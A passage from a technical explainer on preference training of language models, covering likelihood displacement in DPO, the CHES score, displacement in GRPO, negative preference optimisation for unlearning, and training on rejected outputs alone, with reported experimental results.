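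DPO does not normally cause a severe collapse. When Fisch and colleagues trained a model on ordinary comparisons of helpfulness, an AI judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the starting model's in 64.2% of cases, compared with 65.8% for their best alternative. DPO can therefore work well with a suitable starting model and stopping point, even though its loss does not guarantee a good result.

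That alternative trains the model to match the finite reward gaps given by a set of separate reward models, which removes the incentive to widen every gap without limit. Matching the gaps does not fix how much probability the pair should have, since probabilities of 0.9 and 0.09 have the same ratio as 0.01 and 0.001. The method therefore also penalises the model for making responses that the reference model often gives much less likely. This penalty keeps probability on responses that nobody has judged, whether or not they are acceptable, so it protects their quality only if the reference model was already good.

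## When training also lowers the preferred response

Training a real model with DPO often makes the preferred response less likely, although a DPO step would always make it more likely if every response had its own score. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B with DPO and found that the average log probability of both the preferred and rejected responses fell, even on comparisons they had kept out of training. Razin and colleagues attribute this effect, called likelihood displacement, to the parameters that responses share.

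### How lowering one response can lower the other

Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g^+ - g^-$. If the step is small, it changes the preferred response's log probability by an amount proportional to

$$\|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-.$$

The first term comes from raising the preferred response, and the second is a side effect of lowering the dispreferred response. If the same parameter changes would raise both responses, $g^+ \cdot g^-$ is positive, so lowering one also tends to lower the other. Yang and colleagues found that this product was positive for 71.4% of the test comparisons in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

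The preferred response becomes less likely only if the product exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$, not just zero, which requires $g^-$ to be longer than $g^+$. This can easily happen when the model already gives the preferred response a high probability, because $g^+$ is then short.

### A model that learns to prefer "No" to "Never"

An invented example shows the effect. Before it predicts a token, a language model condenses the prompt and the preceding tokens into a list of numbers called the *hidden state*, h. Each token z in the vocabulary has a vector $w_z$, and the token's score is $w_z \cdot h$. The model in this example has only three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. Each score also includes a fixed offset, which sets the starting probabilities, and training can change only the hidden state.

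To make "No" more likely relative to "Never", training moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors:

$$w_{\text{No}} - w_{\text{Never}} = (-1, 1) - (-1.5, 1) = (0.5, 0).$$

A step of size 2 adds (1, 0) to the hidden state, so each token's score changes by the first number in its vector.

| Token | Vector | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
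| No | (−1, 1) | 0.80 | −1 | 0.635 |
| Never | (−1.5, 1) | 0.15 | −1.5 | 0.072 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | 0.05 | +1 | 0.293 |

The step makes "No" 8.8 times as likely as "Never", up from 5.3 times, and with β at 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.668. But "No" itself has become less likely, and "Yes", which was not in the comparison, is almost six times as likely as before. A second step of the same size would raise the probability of "Yes" to 0.76.

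The first number in each vector separates negative answers from positive ones, and "Never" is further to the negative side than "No", so moving away from "Never" means moving towards "Yes".

If training could change only the token vectors, a step would add a multiple of h to the vector for "No" and subtract the same multiple from the vector for "Never". The score for "Yes" would stay the same, and "No" would become more likely, just as if each token had its own score. Razin and colleagues prove that displacement cannot occur in this case. Real training also changes the hidden states, so the outcome depends on which change has the stronger effect.

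### Three theorems about displacement

Razin and colleagues analyse the general case by treating every hidden state and every token vector as a separate set of adjustable parameters. They also assume that training takes very small steps.

Theorem 1 covers a single prompt with one-token responses. Let $w_+$ and $w_-$ be the vectors of the preferred and dispreferred tokens, and let $p_z$ be the probability of any other token z. The downward push on the preferred token grows with

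$$w_+ \cdot w_- + \sum_{z} p_z\, w_z \cdot (w_+ - w_-).$$

The first term is large when the vectors of the two tokens in the comparison point the same way. The second is large when likely alternatives lie in the direction of the step. Other terms in the full formula raise the preferred token's probability, so it falls only if these two terms outweigh them.

According to Theorem 2, the log probability of each unjudged token z grows in proportion to $w_z \cdot (w_+ - w_-)$, apart from an amount common to all the unjudged tokens. Subtracting one vector from the other removes what they have in common, so the difference between the vectors for two negative answers need not point towards negative answers. For the models and token pairs they tested, Razin and colleagues found that most of the difference was perpendicular to the preferred token's vector.

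Theorem 3 extends the analysis to longer responses. When training lowers a token in the dispreferred response, it changes the token vectors in proportion to the hidden state at that position. If the preferred response has a similar hidden state somewhere, the same change affects the model's predictions there too. Let $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ be the hidden states from which the model predicts the k-th token of each response. The theorem adds to the downward push

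$$\sum_{k,\,k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'}\; h^+_k \cdot h^-_{k'} \;-\; \sum_{k,\,k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'}\; h^+_k \cdot h^+_{k'}.$$

The coefficients α lie between −2 and 2 and measure how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. On average, more than 69% of them were positive in real models and datasets.

### The CHES score

Setting all these coefficients to 1 gives the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. If $S^+$ is the sum of the hidden states along the preferred response and $S^-$ is the same sum for the dispreferred response, then

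$$\text{CHES} = S^+ \cdot S^- - \|S^+\|^2 = S^+ \cdot (S^- - S^+).$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. Suppose $S^+$ is (2, 1). The score is −5 if $S^-$ is (1, −2), which is perpendicular to $S^+$, 0 if the two sums are equal, and 5 if $S^-$ is (4, 2), which points the same way but is twice as long. The score is highest when the dispreferred response goes further than the preferred one in the same direction, as "Never" does in the example, so it is not quite a measure of similarity.

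When the two responses in a pair are identical, their gradients cancel in DPO, so the pair teaches the model nothing and cannot cause displacement. Yang and colleagues nevertheless give such a pair from UltraFeedback, in which both responses are the single word "Female," as an example of the similarity that causes displacement. A better example is another of their pairs, in which the responses differ only slightly in how they report that someone called Dan got a coke out of a cooler.

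To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the comparisons in two public datasets. They took groups of 512 comparisons from five points in the ranking and trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, training on higher-scoring groups always lowered the log probability of preferred responses more, while training on the lowest-scoring groups raised it. Two other measures of similarity, one based on the wording and one on the final hidden states, did not predict displacement.

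Length may explain part of this success. Hidden states from different responses nearly always have a positive product, so a long dispreferred response tends to have a high score whatever its content. Neither of the other two measures was the difference in length. The researchers used a length-corrected version of the score to filter data.

### Training on a single prompt

Razin and colleagues also looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could find. They gave a model a statement, asked whether it agreed, and trained it on a single comparison between two one-word answers. Each run lasted 100 steps, and they kept only runs in which the loss fell at every step. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over the runs.

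| Model | Preferred and dispreferred answers | Largest fall | Notable gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

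The falls of 0.21 to 0.96 are the largest between any two steps, not the overall change from start to finish. Gemma-2B's probability of "No" was on average 0.84 higher after 100 steps than at the start, despite the earlier fall. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 after five steps, but by the end most of the probability had moved to spellings of "no" with a space in front. The shift to the opposite answer was therefore temporary in these runs. It could still matter because developers often stop training early.

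### Refusals that became less common

The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to each of about 370 unsafe prompts. A separate model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both responses got the same label, a reward model chose between them.

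After one pass of DPO over these comparisons, the refusal rate on the same prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on prompts outside the training data. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the comparison were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", training lowered the probability of the preferred refusal along with that of the rejected one, and some of that probability went to responses that complied.

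The researchers chose the highest learning rate at which training remained stable. It was 50 times the rate in the single-prompt experiments, so a lower rate might have done less damage.

They then trained on only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, and this time the refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when they kept more, the rates fell again. Comparisons between a refusal and a compliant response tended to have lower scores than comparisons between two refusals or two compliant responses, so the filter mostly removed the latter two kinds. Training on either of those kinds alone also lowered the refusal rates.

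Only about 18 comparisons remained after the strictest filter, so the model also had much less training. This could explain why the refusal rates did not fall, but not why they rose. DPO on a separate set of comparisons, each between a refusal and a compliant response written by various other models, caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals.

The main alternative to filtering was to add a supervised term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, to the loss, which directly rewards the model for making the preferred response likely. The term also kept refusals from falling, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

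The supervised term may act slowly because, in the formula for a small step, it adds a push proportional to $\lambda\|g^+\|^2$, which is weak when $g^+$ is short. At the start of the "No" and "Never" example, the supervised term would need 20 times the weight of DPO's own push to keep "No" from falling. Once "No" had fallen to 0.635, an equal weight would be enough.

### When displacement is harmless

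A fall in the preferred response's probability is not always a problem. Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell to 0.03, but the responses that gained most were other spellings of "yes", so a user would hardly have noticed the change.

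The harm from displacement depends partly on how many good responses a prompt has. A request for advice has many, so probability that leaves one of them may well go to another. A maths problem has few correct answers, and Razin and colleagues suggest that this is why several teams have seen DPO reduce scores on maths and reasoning tests. Displacement can also do harm when many responses are acceptable, as it did in the refusal experiment, where the model could have refused in countless ways.

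Neither the loss nor the preferred response's probability distinguishes the two cases. In the single-word experiments, the researchers could see which tokens had gained probability. For longer responses, their theory gives a formula for any particular response but doesn't describe in general which kinds will gain probability. Developers therefore need to sample the trained model's responses and judge them.

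### Other explanations

Razin and colleagues compare their explanation of displacement with several earlier ones. Pal and colleagues (2024) had shown in controlled settings that displacement can occur when the two responses differ by only a few edits. On ordinary preference data, however, the number of edits did not predict displacement. Similar wording may matter only because it often produces similar hidden states.

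Tajwar and colleagues (2024) attributed displacement to limited model capacity and many training examples. But it also occurred when a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a single comparison, which such a model can easily fit. Additional examples can still make displacement worse. If a model treats two prompts similarly, training it to prefer "Sure" after one can also make "Sure" more likely after the other, which lowers the probability of the answer preferred there.

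Rafailov and colleagues (2024) proposed a third explanation, that displacement results from the supervised training that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues repeated the single-prompt experiments without that stage and still saw falls of 0.10 to 0.99.

These experiments show that none of these factors is necessary, but the factors may still contribute in some cases. Razin and colleagues' objection to the squeezing effect has the same limit. They point out that in the simple classifier Ren and Sutherland analysed, the upward push on the preferred response always outweighs the squeezing, so squeezing alone cannot explain why that response falls. Squeezing may still help determine where the lost probability goes.

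Their theory also has limits, since it describes the effect of very small steps and ignores how a real network computes its hidden states. The CHES experiments suggest that it still captures an important cause.

### Alternatives to filtering

Displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works that discuss DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero. Researchers now disagree mainly about how to handle the comparisons that cause displacement.

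Yang and colleagues keep every comparison but multiply the dispreferred response's term in the loss by a number f between 0 and 1. The change in the preferred response's log probability is then proportional to $\|g^+\|^2 - f\, g^+ \cdot g^-$. Shrinking this term raised the probability of preferred responses and improved the model's answers, but narrowed the gap between the two responses, which DPO is meant to widen.

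They recommend values of f close to 1 to limit this loss. In the "No" and "Never" example, f would have to be below 0.05 to keep "No" from falling at first, which would remove almost all the push against "Never". A mild correction may therefore reduce average displacement without preventing the worst cases.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that filtering throws away useful information. They use ordinary training for clear comparisons and a different method for pairs that the model does not clearly distinguish. This method makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred response less likely, and combines the results into a direction for the next training step. Unlike the DPO loss, this check requires the preferred response itself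 to become more likely. The method outperformed existing methods across several model families, and measurements on individual pairs were consistent with less displacement.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) also keeps the difficult comparisons. On Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, its method did better than both DPO with a supervised term and a DPO variant that adds a penalty whenever the preferred response's probability falls below its initial value.

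These results don't directly contradict the refusal experiment. They come from general preference data, where a close comparison may contain useful information about quality, while most comparisons in the refusal experiment were between two responses of the kind the researchers wanted. Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES would help with general instruction following.

None of the measurements of displacement described here used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. When Zhang and colleagues trained their 72-billion-parameter model, ordinary DPO did worse than supervised training on nine of twelve scores. Displacement might have contributed, but low scores alone do not show that preferred responses became less likely. *ACPO* (2026) addresses displacement in models that take images and text.

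### Displacement in reinforcement learning

The effect extends beyond comparisons. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method for teaching models to reason, has a model answer each question several times. It then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. If correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and a proportion p of the answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. When six of eight answers are correct, these weights are 0.58 and −1.73, so each wrong answer counts three times as much as each correct one.

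Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how a single GRPO step on each question changed the likelihood of its correct answers, resetting the model each time. For some questions the correct answers became less likely, and for many others their likelihood barely rose. When the researchers removed the downward push on wrong answers, the likelihood of the correct ones usually rose much more. The model had written all the answers itself, so displacement does not require responses that the model would rarely produce.

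The smallest gains came on questions where the wrong answers were nearly right. One question was how many odd prime numbers are below 30. A wrong answer followed the same steps as a correct one but left out 29, so it counted eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises every token of such an answer equally, including those in the correct steps it shares with correct answers. The researchers extended Razin and colleagues' third theorem to this setting and used it to find the tokens whose penalties did the most harm.

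Removing all the penalties lowered one model's average score on five maths benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%, so the model had been learning from its mistakes. Weakening the penalties only on the harmful tokens raised average scores by between 0.8 and 2.4 points across models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The largest gain came almost entirely from one benchmark, so its exact size means little.

Displacement can be more damaging when a model uses tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine. The probability of correct responses hardly changed at first, then fell slowly from about step 60, even though the models' reward was still rising. After step 120 it dropped sharply, the gradients grew out of control and training collapsed. Between steps 120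 and 140, a single update made the correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions tested.

Here too, the wrong responses contained good steps. By training step 140, about 60% of them began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response, and GRPO penalised those searches because the final answer was wrong. As the model assigned lower probability to its responses, the penalties had a greater effect, which lowered the probability further.

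The researchers added a penalty that applies only when a step of the response becomes less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. Training no longer collapsed, and average performance was 45% higher than with ordinary GRPO for the smaller model and 37% higher for the larger one. This is evidence that displacement helped cause the collapse, although such a penalty also makes the model change more slowly, which could itself stabilise training.

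## Training on rejected outputs alone

Some training methods work without preferred responses, even though lowering the probability of a rejected output can shift that probability to almost any other output. The simplest of these methods fails quickly, but another has made language models better at mathematics by penalising only their wrong answers.

### Gradient ascent and its collapse

Ordinary training raises the log probability of example texts. *Gradient ascent* does the reverse and lowers the log probability of unwanted ones. Researchers use it mainly for *unlearning*, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain texts, such as private information. If F is the set of texts to forget, the loss is

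$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

This loss has no minimum because a log probability can decrease without limit. The gradient with respect to an output's score also does not shrink as the output becomes less likely. *RIFT* (2026) proves the related result that the derivative of such a loss with respect to the output's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

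Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They first trained Llama 2 7B on all the authors, then used gradient ascent to make it forget some of them. The model's performance on everything else soon dropped to zero, and it began to write gibberish. When the task was to forget only two authors, the results were best after six steps and then quickly got worse. The best stopping point varied from task to task with no clear pattern, so stopping early was not a reliable fix.

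### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), is DPO with the preferred response removed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Its gradient is the gradient of the previous loss multiplied by a weight for each text,

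$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^\beta}.$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. If β is 0.1 and each token of a 50-token answer has become half as likely, the weight is 0.06. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple classifier, the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

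On TOFU, only NPO and its variants made the model convincingly forget 5% of the authors. To forget 10% without losing much else, the model also needed a *retain loss*, which trains it on positive examples, the texts it should keep. Increasing its weight from 0 to 2 improved both the forgetting and the model's other abilities, perhaps because the retain loss preserved ordinary sentence patterns while NPO removed particular facts.

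After NPO training, the model answered questions about a forgotten author in fluent sentences with the wrong facts. This counts as success in unlearning, where any plausible answer is acceptable. NPO therefore shows that a model can move away from rejected text and stay fluent, but not that it can find the right answer.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* collected the answers that a model gave at the end of NPO training, then estimated at earlier checkpoints whether the next training step would make those answers more likely. The estimates showed that it would throughout training, for Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The rejections thus moved each model steadily towards a particular set of answers that nobody had specified. The test doesn't show whether those answers were good, because it uses whatever answers the model gives at the end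 of training.

### Human rejections anchored to the model's own responses

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, wanted to make a model less harmful without using any human-preferred responses. They had found that many preferred responses in safety datasets were themselves toxic, and only slightly less harmful than the dispreferred ones. Their method keeps the human-labelled bad response $y^-$ and replaces the preferred response with several responses that the model itself wrote. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the amount by which a response's log probability exceeds its value under the reference model, and let $\bar{\Delta}$ be the average of this amount over the model's own responses. With α and β setting the strength of the two pushes, the loss is

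$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\bar{\Delta} - \alpha\,\Delta(y^-)\right)\right].$$

Training lowers the probability of the bad response and uses the model's own responses to maintain the probability of the kind of text the model already writes. No person or reward model judges these responses, but the researchers sampled them with added instructions, some of them moral, to make them more varied and less harmful.

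The researchers trained Alpaca 7B on about 14,000 prompts, with 11 of its own responses to each. Reward models scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with the original model's and could call a tie, so a win rate below 50% does not necessarily mean a model got worse.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate over original |
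|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent on bad responses | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| Bad responses only, with an NPO-style loss | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| DPO with human-preferred responses | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| Anchored method, no added instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |
| Anchored method | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |

The anchored method reduced harmfulness most, but nearly all of its advantage disappeared when the researchers sampled the anchors without the added instructions. The useful positive information, what a harmless reply looks like, was therefore already in Alpaca, and the instructions brought it out.

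The rejections did not make the model more helpful. In a separate experiment with Phi-3-mini, Duan and colleagues added good responses selected with the help of GPT-4o. Harmfulness hardly changed (−15.13 to −15.35), while helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

### Penalising only wrong answers in mathematics

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) provides the strongest evidence for training on rejected outputs alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems. The model answered each problem eight times, and a program checked the final answers. One version of the training only raised the probability of right answers, and another only lowered the probability of wrong ones. They compared both versions with PPO and GRPO, which train on both right and wrong answers.

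They measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 percentages for the MATH test set and two mathematics competitions.

| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
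| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Penalising wrong answers alone worked about as well as the full methods on a single attempt, although training never directly raised the probability of a right answer. With 256 attempts, it matched or beat all of them. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, its lead over the untrained model was two problems.

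Reinforcing only right answers also improved accuracy on the first attempt, but it made the model's answers less diverse. On MATH, the untrained model overtook it with just four attempts. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads probability across its predictions, fell quickly under right-only training but stayed close to its original level under wrong-only training.

Combining the two pushes, with the upward one at a tenth of its usual weight, gave 76.6% on MATH with one attempt and 96.7% with 256. Zhu and colleagues report that wrong-only training noticeably lowered performance when it continued for hundreds of steps, a problem this mixture avoided.

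### Why the two objectives agree on average

Every answer in these experiments is either right or wrong, so the two probabilities add up to one. It follows from Zhu and colleagues' definitions that the loss for wrong answers differs from the loss for right ones only by a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}} = P_\theta(\text{wrong}) = 1 - P_\theta(\text{right}) = 1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}.$$

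The two losses therefore have the same gradient. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 to two right answers, R and S, and 0.5 to a wrong answer, W. Under either method, a step of size 1 changes the scores of R, S and W by +0.15, +0.10 and −0.25, averaged over the answers the model might draw.

Individual steps are very different, as the next table shows.

| Answer | Before | After reinforcing R | After penalising W |
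|---|---|---|---|
| R (right) | 0.300 | 0.564 | 0.425 |
| S (right) | 0.200 | 0.153 | 0.256 |
| W (wrong) | 0.500 | 0.283 | 0.318 |

Reinforcing R takes probability from S, which is also right, while penalising W raises both. With many fresh samples the differences would average out, because the model would sometimes draw S instead. But Zhu and colleagues' model saw only eight answers per problem and took several training steps on each batch, so right answers that happened not to come up could lose out. (The losses used in practice also limit large changes, which makes the match inexact.)

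Rejection is informative here because the checker labels every answer, which means that any answer it does not reject is right. The students who heard only "wrong" could likewise infer that an answer was right when they heard nothing.

### The model must already produce good answers

Four conditions held in the successful mathematics experiments. The model already assigned some probability to correct answers, the rejected answers came from the current model, a program could check every answer, and the probability removed from rejected answers mostly moved to sensible alternatives. Other experiments have lacked one or more of these conditions.

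Suppose a problem has one right answer, which the model gives with probability p. A training step against wrong answers raises the right answer's score, on average, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. If the model never gives the right answer, rejections only move probability from some wrong answers to others.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested training on wrong answers alone, using tasks that were familiar or unfamiliar to the models. On 500 maths problems, a familiar task, Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.8% before training. Wrong-only training raised this to 68.7%, right-only training to 70.3% and training on both to 71.0%. On a set of unfamiliar logic puzzles, right-only training raised the model's score from 1.5% to 24.8%, while wrong-only training produced almost no improvement. On the same puzzles,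 Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.8% to 13.0% with right-only training and did not improve with wrong-only training.

On average, the two methods should still push the model in the same direction on these puzzles. But a rare success concentrates its push on the right answer, while rejections spread the same push over a great many wrong answers, where sampling noise can easily hide it. This is probably why right answers were so much more useful when the model seldom found one.

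A model could also be familiar with a test because it has memorised it. Given the first 60% of a problem from the maths set, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 21% of cases. Wu and colleagues argue that leaked problems are not the main explanation, because similar results appeared on tasks with no sign of leakage. On one such set of puzzles, training only on wrong answers raised Llama's score from 60.4% to 67.2%.

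Training on problems where every attempt fails can do harm. *NGRPO* (2025) found that giving each wrong answer a fixed penalty can easily make training collapse, and warns particularly about groups of answers that are all wrong. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) points out that a penalty barely changes a token with a probability close to 1, because such a token produces almost no gradient. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage because it preserves the grammar and common knowledge that wrong answers also contain, but it equally preserves errors the model is confident about.

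### Rejecting the model's own current outputs

In the earlier example with four outputs, the teacher rejected D, which had a probability of 0.02, and most of the probability that moved went to the already dominant A. If the rejections had come from the model's own samples, D would have come up about once in 50 samples. The average push on its score would have been 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, instead of 0.98. As D became rarer, the rejections would have almost stopped.

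When rejected outputs are sampled from the current model, an output is penalised less often as the model becomes less likely to write it. Each rejection also targets something the model still gets wrong, as a counterexample to a learner's guess does. Gradient ascent on a fixed set of rejected texts keeps lowering a text's probability however unlikely the text has become. NPO limits this with a weight that compares the text's probability under the current model with its probability under the reference model. The two models are the same at the start, so the weight begins at full strength even for a text the model would almost never write. This matters less in unlearning, where the model has already learned the text it is supposed to forget.

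Duan and colleagues also used a fixed set of rejected responses, and their method needed the anchor. Without it, harmfulness rose from −4.27 to −0.91. But using samples from the current model is not enough for lasting stability, since Zhu and colleagues' models also declined under prolonged training on wrong responses alone.

### What a checker has to catch

Penalising wrong answers is equivalent to reinforcing right ones only if the checker catches every error. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, study checkers that can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. For example, a program that fails a public test has a fault, but one that passes may fail on other inputs. On one set of programming problems, 64.5% of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests were wrong.

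GRPO would reinforce those faulty programs. Xu and colleagues instead apply the NPO loss to the rejected answers and never directly raise the probability of the others. They multiply the loss for each problem by the fraction of the model's 16 attempts that passed. If four passed, the loss is multiplied by a quarter, and if none passed, the problem has no effect on training. The method therefore uses the number of passing answers as a sign that the model can produce something better, but it does not use their content. It did better than plain NPO and better than penalising wrong answers without this weight.

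The table shows pass@k for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with each program checked for correctness against a complete set of tests.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

The gain is large with many attempts, but a user who wants one program would do much better with GRPO. Achieving the 67.0% in practice also requires picking out the right program from 512 candidates, which an incomplete checker cannot reliably do.

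The advantage shrinks when the checker misses most errors. On a set of difficult maths problems, Qwen3-8B had to check its own answers. It was nearly always right when it rejected an answer, but it caught only about 9% of the wrong ones. This was the only one of the ten cases tested where GRPO scored higher with 16 attempts, at 77.0% against 76.5%.

*EAPO* (2026) compared the two kinds of training on open-ended questions, again with Qwen3-8B. Reward rose faster when the model trained only on bad responses than when it trained only on good ones, so the approach is not limited to mathematics. But a rising reward shows only that the model's outputs are scoring higher with whatever assigns the reward.

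### Where the removed probability goes

Zhu and colleagues think their method works because the probability removed from rejected outputs goes to alternatives that were already plausible under the model. They add that the updates stop once the model no longer makes mistakes.

Neither helps much if the plausible alternatives are also wrong. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison with three models and got a different result for each. Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved when trained only on wrong answers, though less than with both right and wrong ones. A 7B model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 got worse with either kind alone. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress with only wrong answers. Training kept moving probability away from its likely tokens, so irrelevant ones became more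 common, and the model eventually produced garbled text.

Reinforcing only right answers also went wrong for Qwen3-8B-Base, which learned to guess without working through the problem. Tang and colleagues conclude that models need to train on both right and wrong answers. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Math did best when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones.

When training uses both accepted and rejected outputs, the rejections may no longer determine which answers the model moves towards. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* applied its checkpoint test to PPO and GRPO and found that updates raising the probability of sampled outputs moved models towards the answers they gave at the end of training. Updates lowering the probability of sampled outputs mostly opposed this movement, which may have kept other answers available for longer.

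### What the pretrained model contributes

These results suggest that the positive information comes from the pretrained model, and that rejections only uncover it. Pretraining consists largely of imitating text that people wrote, so the model has already been trained on a vast number of positive examples. The model's success therefore does not contradict the result that rejections alone cannot rule out an overly strict rule.

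Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which can answer either directly or after a long stretch of reasoning, to answer directly. Training on wrong answers alone raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0% with one attempt per problem, almost the 94.5% that the original model achieved in its reasoning mode. The model already had this ability, but reinforcing right answers alone failed to bring it out and made the model worse on MATH.

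The programming results are harder to explain this way, because Xu and colleagues' model solved problems that the original model failed in 512 attempts. Rejections may still not have taught it anything entirely new, since a solution that the original model writes once in 5,000 attempts would be missing from 512 attempts about 90% of the time. Rejections on one problem can also change how the model approaches others, because the same parameters produce all its answers.

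Random rewards give a rough measure of how much a model can improve without any information about which answers are right. When Wu and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B's answers at random, its score on the 500 maths problems rose from 40.8% to 57.5%. Training that penalised only wrong answers raised it to 68.7%, so the model might have made more than half of that gain without any information from the checker. Llama 3.1 8B, which was weaker at mathematics, fell from 32.5% to 26.8% with random rewards but rose to 36.9% with wrong-only training. Llama must therefore have learned something from the rejections about which of its possible answers to avoid, though it had to produce the right answers itself.

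## Choosing preference data

A helpful teacher can convey a rule that requires 20 of 40 features by choosing 20 rejected replies to show, whereas random rejections would have to number in the millions. The learner has to know when the teacher has finished, unless it is also shown one accepted reply.

The accepted reply has exactly the 20 required features, which shows that the rule requires none of the others. Each rejected reply is a copy of the accepted one with one required feature removed. The accepted reply also lacks the optional features, so their absence can't explain a rejection, and each rejection proves that the rule requires the removed feature. Only one of about a trillion possible rules fits all 21 examples.

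A set of labelled examples that fits only one hypothesis in a class is a *teaching set* for that hypothesis. In the 1990s, Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns measured how hard a class is to teach by the size of the smallest teaching set for the hypothesis that needs the most examples.

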